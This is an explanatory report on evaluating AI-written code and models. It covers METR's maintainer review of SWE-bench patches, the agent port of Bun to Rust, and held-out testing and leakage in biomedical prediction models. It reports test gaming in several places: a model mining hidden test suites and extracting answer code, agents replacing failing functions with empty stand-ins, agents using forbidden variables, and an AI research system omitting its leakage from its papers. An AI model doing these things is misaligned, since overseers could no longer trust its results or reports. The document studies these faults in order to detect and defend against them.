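A project's maintainers, who decide which changes go in, may not want a patch even if it passes sound tests. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests (METR, 2026). The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025 and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without knowing which patches were human-written.

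The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had adopted every one. METR divides by this figure to correct for the maintainers' inconsistency. For example, if they accept 34% of a model's patches, the corrected rate is 34/68, or 50%. On average, the acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test score with this correction and 35 points below without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

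The maintainers rejected many of the patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to check. They rejected others because the patch broke other code or failed to solve the problem, and only those are false acceptances by the tests. METR found the opposite error, where the tests rejected a patch that a maintainer would accept, in just one task in 27. That rate is much lower than OpenAI's audit might suggest, probably because OpenAI had selected tasks that a model kept failing.

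The study has other limits. The models got a single attempt, whereas a human developer would receive comments and revise the patch. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study is a year old. The correction rests on only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

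METR also expressed the gap as a difference in time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon, but less sure of the exact values.

### When the tested system exploits the test

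A wrong program may pass a flawed test by accident. An AI agent that can run code may also look for ways to pass without doing the task, and the result then depends on how the tester counts such cases. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's own software tasks. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested in the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In some runs, the model used its intermediate submissions to get information about a hidden test suite. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

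| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

All three rows use the same model and runs, yet the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of the estimates a robust measurement. The first row is the right way to count for someone who wants to know whether the agent did the work, since a program that passes by revealing the tests does not do its job. But that row may understate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had been unavailable. Excluding the cheating attempts instead would leave no data for several of the longest tasks.

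Even the lowest figure assumes that METR noticed the cheating. Every attempt it missed counts as a success. Anyone who uses hidden tests on an agent's work can reduce this risk by running them where the agent has no access, reporting back as little as possible, and reading the record of what the agent did. METR suspects that the wording of the task also affects how often a model cheats. (OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says that it made no changes to its conclusions as a result.)

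### The Bun port

In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had more than half a million lines of code and over 22 million downloads a month, and an existing test suite was the main check on the translation. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, chose Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that up to 64 Claude agents at a time did the work in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Sumner has a conflict of interest, since he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

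The port was possible because Bun's tests don't depend on the language Bun is written in. They are written in TypeScript and test Bun from the outside, so they could serve as a conformance suite, a set of tests that any version of the program must pass (Willison, 2026). On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million checks.

The agents first translated all 1,448 Zig files, and two other agents reviewed each translation. The reviewers saw the changes but not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, followed by the failing tests. Two days after the first full run of the suite, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms.

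The agents could see these tests and retried until they passed, which is the situation that hidden tests are meant to prevent. At an earlier stage, some agents removed compiler errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty stand-ins, and Sumner had to change the reviewers' instructions to stop this. Before merging, he checked by hand that the tests were running, and he reports that the agents had skipped or deleted none. Cheating on over 60,000 varied tests would also be harder than cheating on a handful, but even that many tests wouldn't reveal a fault in behaviour that none of them covers.

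By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but no longer did. Sumner says all 19 are fixed and describes four causes in detail. The last column of the table lists a test that could have exposed each one.

| What changed in the port | What went wrong | A test that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary step was inside a debugging check, which Rust removes from release builds | Reloading a changed web page sometimes failed, but only in the release build | An example test run on the release build |
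| A conversion routine stopped ignoring a leftover byte | Certain text with an odd number of bytes crashed the program | Random byte strings, compared with the Zig version |
| A temporary value stayed in the code | The limit on stored filenames fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, which real projects exceeded | An example test with a very large project |
| Colour codes were handled after the text went in, not before | A package name appeared as "oxfmtr" instead of "oxfmt" | Printed output, compared with the Zig version |

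The first case is easy to miss because the Zig and Rust lines look almost identical but have different meanings. Sumner says most of the regressions came from code of this kind.

Three weeks after the merge, Sumner (2026) worked through 2,327 notes that the port had left in the code (*Resolve the audited TODO(port)/TODO(b2)/PORT NOTE backlog*). Many were out of date, but some marked what he calls "real small bugs". The team also began to fuzz all of Bun's parsers around the clock, and by July, 100 billion runs had led to around 15 fixes. Sumner doesn't say how many of those bugs were new and how many the agents had copied from the Zig version.

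The suite had also missed bugs before the port. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixes, and a program with such bugs can pass all its tests only if no test covers them. A port that passes the same suite could therefore be as faulty as the original, or have bugs in new places.

Reports from users have been good so far, though some come from interested parties. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed the change. Prisma, a company that runs the port in production, found that it behaved better than the previous stable release under Prisma's own conditions. Prisma adds that people still need to review the translated code and audit the parts marked `unsafe`, where the Rust compiler can't fully check how the program uses memory. In July, these parts made up about 4% of Bun's Rust code.

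Bun has a second oracle because it is also supposed to behave like Node.js, an older and more widely used program for running JavaScript. *Bun 1.4* (2026), which announced the first release in Rust on 20 August, reports that the developers added 1,517 tests from Node.js's own suite. Bun passes 97% of Node's tests for several of the main components. Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) listed 202 fixed issues. Not all of these were porting mistakes, since a new release also deals with older faults and users' requests.

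## Testing a biomedical model on data it has not seen

Bun's developers knew the right answer to every test before the agents started work. For the preterm-birth model, the right answers come from birth records, which are scarce. A record that has influenced the model can no longer be used to test it fairly, so the steps of a held-out test have to follow a strict order.

### The procedure

Suppose a team has vaginal samples and birth records from several hospitals, and an AI agent will write the code for the model.

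1. State the prediction, the patients and the moment of use. For example, the model will estimate at a woman's 20-week appointment how likely she is to deliver before 37 weeks. This rules out any measurement taken after week 20, however well it predicts.
2. Split the patients into a training group and a test group. All samples from one woman go into the same group, because otherwise the model could do well by recognising her bacteria. If doctors will use the model at new hospitals, the team should keep back whole hospitals. If they will use it on future patients, it should keep back the most recent ones. The organisers of the preterm-birth competition kept back two complete datasets.
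3. Fit every preprocessing step on the training data only. Preprocessing is whatever the code does to the raw measurements before the model uses them, such as rescaling them, filling in missing values or choosing which ones to keep.
4. Fix the model. This includes its fitted numbers, the preprocessing and any threshold above which a doctor should act.
5. Score it once. Ideally, someone outside the team holds the test patients' outcomes, receives the model's predictions and calculates the score with separate code.
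6. Report the score with its uncertainty, the number of patients and the number who had the outcome.

Programmers often get the third step wrong. Suppose the level of one bacterium averages 50 in the training group, with a standard deviation of 10. The code subtracts 50 and divides by 10, so a level of 65 becomes 1.5. A test patient with a level of 65 must also get 1.5, even if the test group averages 55. This is because the model will be used on patients who arrive one at a time, with no group to average.

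The measurements a model uses should also be chosen from the training data alone. In one of the competitions, each placenta sample came with about 360,000 measurements. If the code picks the 100 that best predict age across all placentas and only then splits the data, the test placentas have already influenced the model. Sarwal and colleagues call this a common reason for overstated accuracy. They report that none of the language models that produced working code tried to pass information between the training and test sets.

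A team usually wants to compare several kinds of model before choosing one. It can't use the test group for that, but it can use the training group through cross-validation. With 1,000 training patients, the code might form five groups of 200, fit a model on four groups, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been used once for scoring. The team then compares each kind of model's average over the five scores. Every patient is used for both fitting and scoring, but no model is scored on patients used to fit it.

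The winner's cross-validation score can't replace the final test. The team chose the winner by that score, so part of the score is likely to be luck. The score also comes from five temporary models, while the team will use a sixth, fitted to all 1,000 patients. And all five groups come from the same source, so the score doesn't show how well the model would do at a hospital that supplied no data. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline, classes cross-validation as internal validation, which means evaluating a model on the population it was developed on.

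### Why the test works

Give each test patient a mark, for instance 1 if the model classifies her correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Let μ be the average mark the model would get over the whole population of interest. If the model was fixed before anyone drew the test patients, the expected mark of each randomly drawn patient is μ, and so is the expected average of all *n* marks:

E[(*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₙ) / *n*] = μ.

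If the draws are also independent, the standard error of the average (its typical distance from μ) is σ/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of the marks. For marks between 0 and 1, the chance that the average misses μ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2*n*ε²), by Hoeffding's inequality. With 1,000 patients and ε = 0.05, this bound is about 1.3%.

This argument does not depend on how the model works. The limit is the same for a formula with three inputs and for a neural network with a billion, so people can test a model even if nobody understands it well enough to prove anything useful about it.

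The argument fails if the model depends on the test patients. A model that stored the outcome of every patient in its training data would predict all of those outcomes correctly, but its score on them would give no information about μ. A language model's training data may include published papers about the test patients. *CT Open* (2026), a test of how well AI systems predict the results of clinical trials, keeps adding new trials so that a system can't score by recall.

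Repeated samples from the same patient are not independent. If 40 women each give ten samples, and each woman's ten samples always give the same result, the 400 samples carry only as much information as 40. A standard error calculated as if all 400 were independent will be too small by a factor of about three (√10).

The population matters as well. If all the test patients come from one hospital, μ is the model's performance at that hospital.

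### Sensitivity, specificity, AUROC and calibration

These four measures describe different things about a model, and seven invented patients are enough to show how.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Delivered early |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes |
| B | 0.7 | no |
| C | 0.6 | yes |
| D | 0.4 | no |
| E | 0.3 | yes |
| F | 0.2 | no |
| G | 0.1 | no |

Sensitivity is the share of affected patients that the model flags, and specificity is the share of unaffected patients that it does not flag. Both depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the model flags A, B and C, so its sensitivity is 2/3 and its specificity is 3/4. With a threshold of 0.25, it also flags D and E, so sensitivity rises to 3/3 and specificity falls to 2/4.

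AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the share of pairs of one affected and one unaffected patient in which the model gives the affected patient the higher risk, with ties counted as half. The table has three affected and four unaffected patients, which makes 12 pairs. A has a higher predicted risk than all four unaffected patients, C than three of them and E than two, so the model ranks 9 of the 12 pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.75. Medical papers often call this number the c statistic. Pairs that share a patient are not independent, so the standard error of an AUROC needs its own formula.

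Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match what happens. The seven risks add up to 3.2, and three women delivered early, so the ratio of observed to expected cases is 3/3.2, or 0.94. If every predicted risk were halved, the order would stay the same and the AUROC would still be 0.75, but the expected number of early deliveries would fall to 1.6 and the ratio would rise to about 1.9. A doctor who relied on the halved risks would tell C that her risk was 30% instead of 60%.

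Predicting the right total isn't enough either, because a model that gave every woman a risk of 3/7 would have a ratio of exactly 1 but an AUROC of 0.5. Collins and colleagues therefore recommend a calibration plot, which shows predicted risk on one axis and observed outcomes on the other. Testers also report the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. This often happens when a model has fitted random variation in its training data.

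### How precise is a sensitivity of 85%?

Suppose a test includes 400 patients, of whom 40 are affected, and the model flags 34 of the 40. Its sensitivity in the test is 34/40, or 85%. Another 40 affected patients would probably give a different figure, so the tester should also report an interval. The Wilson interval is a good choice for proportions in small samples. For a proportion *p* among *n* patients, its limits are

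(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here *p* is 0.85 and *n* is 40, which gives 70.9% to 92.9%. The model may miss as few as one affected patient in 14 or more than one in four.

Only the 40 affected patients among the 400 count towards *n*, because unaffected patients provide no information about sensitivity. The interval is 22 percentage points wide. With 160 affected patients, of whom the model finds 136, the interval runs from 78.7% to 89.7%, or 11 points. Halving the width takes about four times as many affected patients because the width shrinks with the square root of *n*. If one patient in ten is affected, the whole test grows from 400 patients to 1,600.

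Many textbooks give a simpler interval, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which runs from 73.9% to 96.1% in this example. If a model finds all 40 patients, the simple interval runs from 100% to 100%, wrongly implying that there is no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 91.2% to 100%. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, also warn against the simple interval for small samples and extreme proportions. They suggest the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds two successes and two failures to the data.

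Most of the patients a model flags may be unaffected, even if its sensitivity is high. If the same model has a specificity of 80%, it also flags 72 of the 360 unaffected patients, so only 34 of the 106 flagged patients (32%) are affected. As with the accepted outputs in the first table, that share depends on how common the condition is.

### How many patients a test needs

For years, researchers relied on a rule of thumb for sample size. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, now regard such rules as only a starting point. In their method, the tester decides how wide a confidence interval is acceptable for each performance measure,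 calculates how many patients each measure needs, and recruits the largest of these numbers.

One worked example is a model that predicts which adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate. 43% of these patients deteriorate, and the model's expected AUROC is 0.77.

| Measure | Acceptable width of the 95% interval | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.1 | 347 |
| Ratio of observed to expected cases | 0.22 | 423 |
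| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 |

The test therefore needs 949 patients, of whom about 408 will deteriorate. Calibration determines this number, and a test planned around AUROC alone would be far too small to assess it. Riley and colleagues also consider net benefit, which credits the model for affected patients it flags and subtracts a penalty for false alarms, but estimating it here takes fewer patients than estimating calibration. If 5% of patients are likely to have missing data, the team should recruit 999.

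(Anyone who copies the software command in the article should check it first. It asks for a width of 0.12 for the observed/expected ratio, where the text says 0.22. By the published formula, the smaller width would need about 1,400 patients.)

Riley and colleagues also simulated tests that were too small. They assumed that the covid-19 model was perfectly calibrated and drew 100 random test groups of 100 patients each. Among patients with a predicted risk of about 90%, the observed risk on the calibration curves ranged from 60% to 100%. A tester with one of these groups could easily have concluded that the perfectly calibrated model was badly calibrated. With 949 patients, the curves differed by only 5 to 15 percentage points over most of the range. Narrowing the acceptable width for the slope from 0.3 to 0.2 would take 2,137 patients and improve the curves only slightly, so Riley and colleagues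 considered 949 a sensible target.

If doctors will act on a threshold, Whittle and colleagues provide formulas for sensitivity, specificity and related measures, and suggest an interval no wider than 0.1. For sensitivity, the number of patients is

*N* = *s*(1 − *s*) / (SE² × φ),

where *s* is the expected sensitivity, φ is the share of patients who are affected, and SE is the acceptable width divided by 3.92. For a sensitivity of 85%, a width of 0.1 and one affected patient in ten, *N* is about 1,960, with 196 of them affected. Whittle and colleagues want testers to use these formulas in addition to the ones for calibration and AUROC, and only if there is a good clinical reason for the threshold.

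For an AUROC of *C*, the method uses a formula by Newcombe:

SE² = *C*(1 − *C*) × [1 + (*N*/2 − 1)*K*] / (*N*²φ(1 − φ)), where *K* = (1 − *C*)/(2 − *C*) + *C*/(1 + *C*).

The software originally found *N* by trial and error. *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026) shows that the equation can be solved directly, with identical results.

The formula also applies to finished tests. Even if half of the 148 women in the preterm-birth test delivered early, which would make the interval narrowest, an AUROC of 0.57 would have a 95% interval from about 0.48 to 0.66. That interval includes 0.5, which is chance, so a test of this size can't show that the best AI-written model predicts preterm birth at all. A tester would need about 1,250 women to get an interval 0.1 wide around an AUROC of 0.6 in a population where 11% of births are preterm.

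### What the report of a test should contain

The TRIPOD+AI guideline by Collins and colleagues, which replaced a 2015 version, is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or evaluate a prediction model, whether it uses regression or machine learning. Several items match steps of the procedure above. A report should describe the model's intended users and purpose, define the outcome and when it is assessed, and explain how the researchers arrived at the number of patients. It should also list any differences between the development and test data, give the number of patients with the outcome, and report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. The full model should be available in a form others can test.

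A study can meet every item on the checklist and still be badly designed, because the checklist covers reporting, not quality. Reviewers can assess quality with a companion tool, PROBAST+AI. It has 16 questions on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they evaluated it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* (2026), a review that used the tool. The questions include whether the inputs are available when doctors would use the model and whether test data could have leaked into training.

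Many published studies don't contain enough information to answer such questions. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (2026), a review of models that predict a dangerous complication of pregnancy, used the older version of the tool because many of the studies it covered did not report calibration, thresholds or safeguards against leakage. The newer version would mainly have measured poor reporting.

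### The DREAM comparison

A February 2026 study by Sarwal and colleagues is a good test of how well AI-written models perform under this procedure. The tasks came from three DREAM challenges, which are open competitions in biomedical data analysis. Teams receive training data, and the organisers score their models on a test set whose outcomes the teams can't see. Two tasks were to estimate the age of a pregnancy from gene activity in the mother's blood and the age of a placenta from chemical marks on its DNA. The other two were to predict preterm birth and early preterm birth (before 32 weeks) from vaginal bacteria.

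The researchers asked eight language models to write a complete script for each task, once in R and once in Python. They installed the required software packages in advance and did not fix any errors in the scripts. OpenAI's o3-mini-high and GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking each completed at least one task. Among these four language models, 14 of 16 R scripts and 7 of 16 Python scripts ran to the end and produced a score. The other four completed no tasks, so 21 of the 64 scripts produced a score overall.

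Most failures were easy to notice because the script stopped with an error. Some scripts referred to packages that don't exist or variables that weren't in the data. None of the Python scripts loaded the gene-activity data, for which R has well-documented tools.

| Task and measure | Best AI-written model | Median team | Best team | *p*-value, best AI-written model against best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
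| Age of pregnancy, error in weeks | 5.42 | 5.4 | 4.5 | below 0.001 |
| Age of placenta, error in weeks | 1.12 | 2.5 | 1.24 | 0.02 |
| Preterm birth, AUROC | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Early preterm birth, AUROC | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.008 |

The errors in weeks are root-mean-square errors, so one error of three weeks counts as much as nine errors of one week. The *p*-value is the probability of observing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally accurate.

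According to the abstract, the best AI-written models matched or exceeded the median team on all four tasks. Two of the four results were slightly worse than the median, so the claim is fair if "matched" allows for tiny differences. The AI-written model that beat the best team on placental age used ridge regression, a standard method for data with far more measurements than patients, while the winning team used a combination of more complicated models. The *p*-value of 0.02 slightly overstates the evidence because the researchers picked the best of six completed scripts by their test scores, though the organisers had picked the winning team the same way.

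An AUROC of 0.59 on early preterm birth is barely better than guessing, and the best team's 0.92 shows that much better predictions were possible. The *p*-value of 0.08 for preterm birth doesn't show that the AI-written model was as good as the winner's, because a test on at most 148 women was too small to reliably distinguish an AUROC of 0.57 from one of 0.68.

Several conditions favoured the human teams. They had three months, while the language models took up to two minutes. On every task except placental age, the teams could also use additional data or learn from their test-set scores before choosing a final entry, usually from among three to five attempts. The language models got one attempt and, for the two preterm tasks, simpler data.

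The language models also had an advantage, because each AI-written script loaded the test set and calculated its own score, while the competitors never saw the test outcomes. Sarwal and colleagues found no attempt to exploit this. A stricter design would have given the scripts only the test patients' measurements and collected their predictions.

The language models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the completion rates are out of date. Newer benchmarks test agents, which can correct a script that fails. According to *BioAgent Bench* (2026), leading agents complete standard analyses of biological data with high success rates. But they sometimes choose the wrong input file for superficial reasons, fail to check their inputs properly, or get distracted by irrelevant material. These errors may be harder to notice than those in the DREAM study because they don't stop the script.

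Other benchmarks are closer to the DREAM tasks. In *BioXArena*, Li and colleagues (2026) have agents build prediction models for 76 biomedical tasks, and *BioDyad* (2026) presents a newer agent system that competes on the same tasks. *CT Open* found that traditional statistical models remained competitive with systems built on language models at predicting the results of clinical trials. This suggests that language models might do better by training statistical models, as the scripts in the DREAM study did, than by making the predictions themselves.

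### The fitted model, the code and the analyst

The error of 1.12 weeks is for one fitted model. It is evidence of how well that model will do on similar placentas, but weaker evidence about the code that produced the fitted model, and weaker still about the language model that wrote the code.

A held-out test can fairly estimate how well a model predicts without anyone first finding every mistake in the training code. If the training script accidentally drops a third of the measurements, the model will probably be worse than it could have been, but it can still score well, and the score is still a fair estimate. A mistake in the scoring code is more serious because it changes the score. If the script scores the model on training patients, or swaps the two outcomes so that an AUROC of 0.41 appears as 0.59, the result is useless. A tester with little time should therefore check the split and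 the scoring code first, or write the scoring code independently.

The hospital must also use the same preprocessing and fitted model as the tester. If an engineer rewrites the code for the hospital's computers and changes how it fills in missing values, the old score no longer applies. The engineer can run both versions on the same patients' data and compare the predictions, as in the differential testing described earlier.

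A confidence interval treats the fitted model as fixed, although the same process would produce a different model from a different sample of training patients. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026) distinguish between evaluating a finished model and evaluating the whole process that produced it. In their case study, variation from the training sample made up 12% of the total variance for the Brier score (the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome) and 78% for the calibration slope. Including it would make the interval about 7% wider for the Brier score and more than twice as wide for the slope.

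Someone who only wants to use the existing model still needs the usual interval. The wider one is for judging how strong the evidence behind the model is, or whether the same process would work again. The difference also matters for individual patients. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (2026) compares models for diagnosing blood clots in the leg and finds that models with similar overall scores can give the same person very different risk estimates.

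An AI system adds another source of variation because it may write different code each time. In the three repeat runs mentioned earlier, the average accuracy matched the original result on five of the seven tasks that o3-mini-high had completed. The original result was higher than the average on one task and lower on another.

Judging a language model as an analyst requires many different tasks, because the statistical sample is made up of tasks rather than patients. The best language model completed 7 of 8 scripts. Even if the scripts were independent, the Wilson interval for its success rate would run from 53% to 98%. They were not independent, because they covered four tasks, each in two programming languages. Repeating those tasks would reduce uncertainty only about the model's performance on them. All four concerned pregnancy and used tabular data without missing values.

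Different language models also should not be counted as independent analysts. On both preterm tasks, the three highest-scoring models wrote scripts that gave identical predictions. Three researchers who each asked a different model and got the same answer might take this as confirmation, when the models had only used the same standard method.

*BiomniBench* (2026) argues that a correct final answer is weak evidence of good analysis, because an agent can recall the answer from memory or reach it through faulty reasoning. Comparing answers with a single reference can also penalise a valid alternative analysis. The benchmark therefore scores each step of an agent's work as well as the result, which again requires a judge who can tell good steps from bad ones.

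Lotz and Wenzel propose dividing the work between the two kinds of check. Their example of the laboratory analyser also applies to any fixed-task tool an agent uses, such as an image-analysis program. The agent's choice of tool and input data remains untested, and a person has to review it. The preterm-birth model has a fixed task, so a hospital could test it this way without having to trust the agent that wrote it.

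## How leakage and repeated use inflate a test score

A held-out score is a fair estimate only if the model doesn't depend on the test patients. Data leakage breaks that condition before the test, when the model picks up information about those patients or information that nobody would have at the time of prediction. Repeated use of the test set also breaks it, because someone changes the model after seeing the score. Both problems usually make the score too high.

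### Four forms of leakage

Suppose each woman in a preterm-birth dataset gave three vaginal samples, and a script randomly puts 80% of the samples into the training group. For any test sample, the chance that the training group contains another sample from the same woman is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. The model can then score well by recognising women whose outcomes were in the training data. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) mentions a study of tissue images that made this mistake. The study claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but tested the model on patients from the training set. A tester can look for this leak by counting the patients who appear in both groups. Repeating the test with all of each patient's samples in one group confirms the leak if the score clearly drops.

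Choosing measurements before splitting the data inflates the test score most when there are many to choose from. Even if the roughly 360,000 measurements from each DREAM placenta were all unrelated to age and to each other, the one most correlated with age among 100 placentas would have a correlation of about 0.45 by chance. If a script picks this measurement using all 100, the correlation will be much the same in the placentas it later sets aside for testing. The best check is to shuffle the outcomes among the patients and rerun everything, including the selection. With shuffled outcomes there is nothing to predict, so a sound procedure averages an AUROC of 0.5 over many shuffles. A higher average means information is leaking.

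Normalising the data before the split usually leaks less, because an average over all patients contains little information about any one of them. It can still bias the result, so the tester should redo the normalisation using only the training group's data to set it, and compare the two scores.

A variable recorded after the diagnosis can pass both of those checks and still leak the outcome to the model. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a model that predicted high blood pressure using the patient's blood-pressure drugs as an input. A doctor who already knows about the drugs doesn't need the prediction. The typical sign is one variable that predicts the outcome almost perfectly by itself, but weaker ones escape notice. The reliable test is to note when each value was recorded, remove any recorded after the moment of prediction, and refit the model.

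Near-duplicates appear when two public collections contain the same scan under different names, or when a script makes artificial copies of rare cases before splitting the data. The model then does much better on test cases that have a close match in the training set. A tester can find the nearest training case for each test case, inspect the closest pairs by eye, and score the model again without the test cases that prove to be duplicates.

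*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes software that runs several of these checks. One demonstration uses 40 simulated patients with three measurements each and variables that are mostly noise. When each patient's measurements are kept on the same side of the split, the model has an AUROC of 0.54. Adding a column with each patient's average outcome raises it to 0.92, even though the split is still correct. On real gene-activity data from several studies, an analysis with leakage scored 0.79, while one guarded against it scored 0.61.

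In simulations without any real signal, the software flagged what Korkmaz calls "peek normalisation" every time, but the simulated leak was a noisy copy of the outcome, which is much easier to detect than ordinary normalisation. The quick version of its permutation test also reacts to any predictive signal, so it can't distinguish a leak from a good model.

### How common leakage has been

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 fields. Every review reported leakage, which affected 294 papers in total. Their eight types of leakage include the forms above, as well as having no test set, training on data from after the test period, and testing on unrepresentative patients. Some autism studies, for example, left out borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose.

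Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 affected papers in 30 fields by May 2024. One entry, a 2021 review by Vandewiele and colleagues, found faults in 21 of 24 papers on models that predict preterm birth from electrical activity in the womb. The list doesn't give a general rate of leakage, because it covers only fields where someone looked for leakage and found it. The count is probably too low for those fields, since most of the reviewers read the papers but not the code.

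Leakage can change a paper's conclusion as well as its score. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars that had published their full code and data. The four papers with errors were the same four that claimed complex models were far better than logistic regression, a standard statistical method. After correction, the advantage disappeared in three and fell from 0.14 to 0.01 AUROC in the fourth. Peer review does not reliably catch leakage. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* reports that a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* had collected over 600 citations before anyone discovered its leakage.

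Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers answer 21 questions about how they ruled out each type of leakage. But reviewers can't verify the answers without the code and data. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) adds that existing checklists haven't kept leaked results out of reviews that combine many studies.

### Leakage in code written by AI agents

Audits of AI-written code have reached different conclusions, partly because they looked for different faults. *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (2026) screened 1,020 AI-written programs and confirmed 22 violations of its rules. Only four involved refitting the preprocessing during prediction, which lets the test patients influence it. *SemPipes* (2026) briefly examined published code from two systems, AIDE and CatDB, and found that both tended to reproduce leakage common on Kaggle, a website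 that hosts data-science competitions. This was a search for examples, so it doesn't show how often the fault occurs.

The most direct evidence concerns variables recorded after the time of prediction. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave agents invented hospital records and asked for a model that predicts death in hospital. The records included length of stay, procedures and later complications, none of which a doctor knows when the patient is admitted. When the instructions gave no time of prediction, agents running GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each used such variables in all ten runs. When told to predict at admission, neither used them in any of its ten runs, though that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 31%.

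An ordinary selection algorithm without a language model chose the same variables, because they improved the score it was set to maximise. The incomplete task description was therefore as much a cause as the agents were. In August 2026, by contrast, two older models used variables they had been instructed not to use, one in nine of ten runs and the other in four of ten, though the full records of those runs no longer exist.

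A high AUROC may not reveal this kind of leak. Bao and colleagues repeated the test on 430,731 real admissions, 2% of which ended in death. The later variables raised AUROC by only 0.07 but raised another measure, AUPRC, by 0.38. AUPRC depends on how many of the flagged patients are affected, so it changes more when the outcome is rare.

Searching for suspicious variable names is no safer. A filter based on names caught the leak in all ten runs, but in none after the researchers renamed the variables, for instance calling length of stay a "severity index". A check that traced each variable to its source and recording time caught the leak every time, but it relies on an accurate record of where each variable came from.

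Other tools inspect the code itself. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that checks notebooks for overlap between training and test data, preprocessing before the split and repeated use of a test set. *MLE-STAR* (2025) describes an agent system in which a language model inspects and corrects the preprocessing code before every run, because the developers had seen AI-written scripts use test data in preprocessing.

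Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two systems that carry out whole research projects would look at the test answers. They secretly reversed 20% or 30% of those answers, so a model built without seeing them could hardly score above 80% or 70%, respectively. A higher score would suggest that the system had seen the answers. One system, The AI Scientist v2, exceeded the limit in five of 20 runs and reached 100% in three of them. It did so because it had tested its models on part of the data or on data it had made up, not because it had looked at the answers. Its papers sometimes left this out.

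Reading the finished paper is a poor way to find such faults. Luo and colleagues planted leakage in half of a set of AI-run projects and had a language model look for it. The model classified 45.5% of the projects correctly from the paper alone, slightly worse than guessing, and 80% when it also had the code and logs.

### When the challenge was in the training text

A language model's training text may contain the challenge's data, test answers or winning solutions, so a script it writes can benefit from them even if the script keeps training and test data separate. Memorised test answers make the score meaningless. A memorised winning solution does less harm because the fitted model may still predict well for new patients, but the score then overstates what the language model could do on a new problem.

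Several kinds of evidence can point to such contamination in a public challenge:

- The language model does much better on challenges published before its training data ends than on similar ones published later.
- It can continue rows of the data file, or list the columns, without having seen the file.
- Its score falls when a tester renames the columns or collects new cases from the same source.
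- Its code contains a winner's unusual constants, or refers to variables that aren't in the data supplied.

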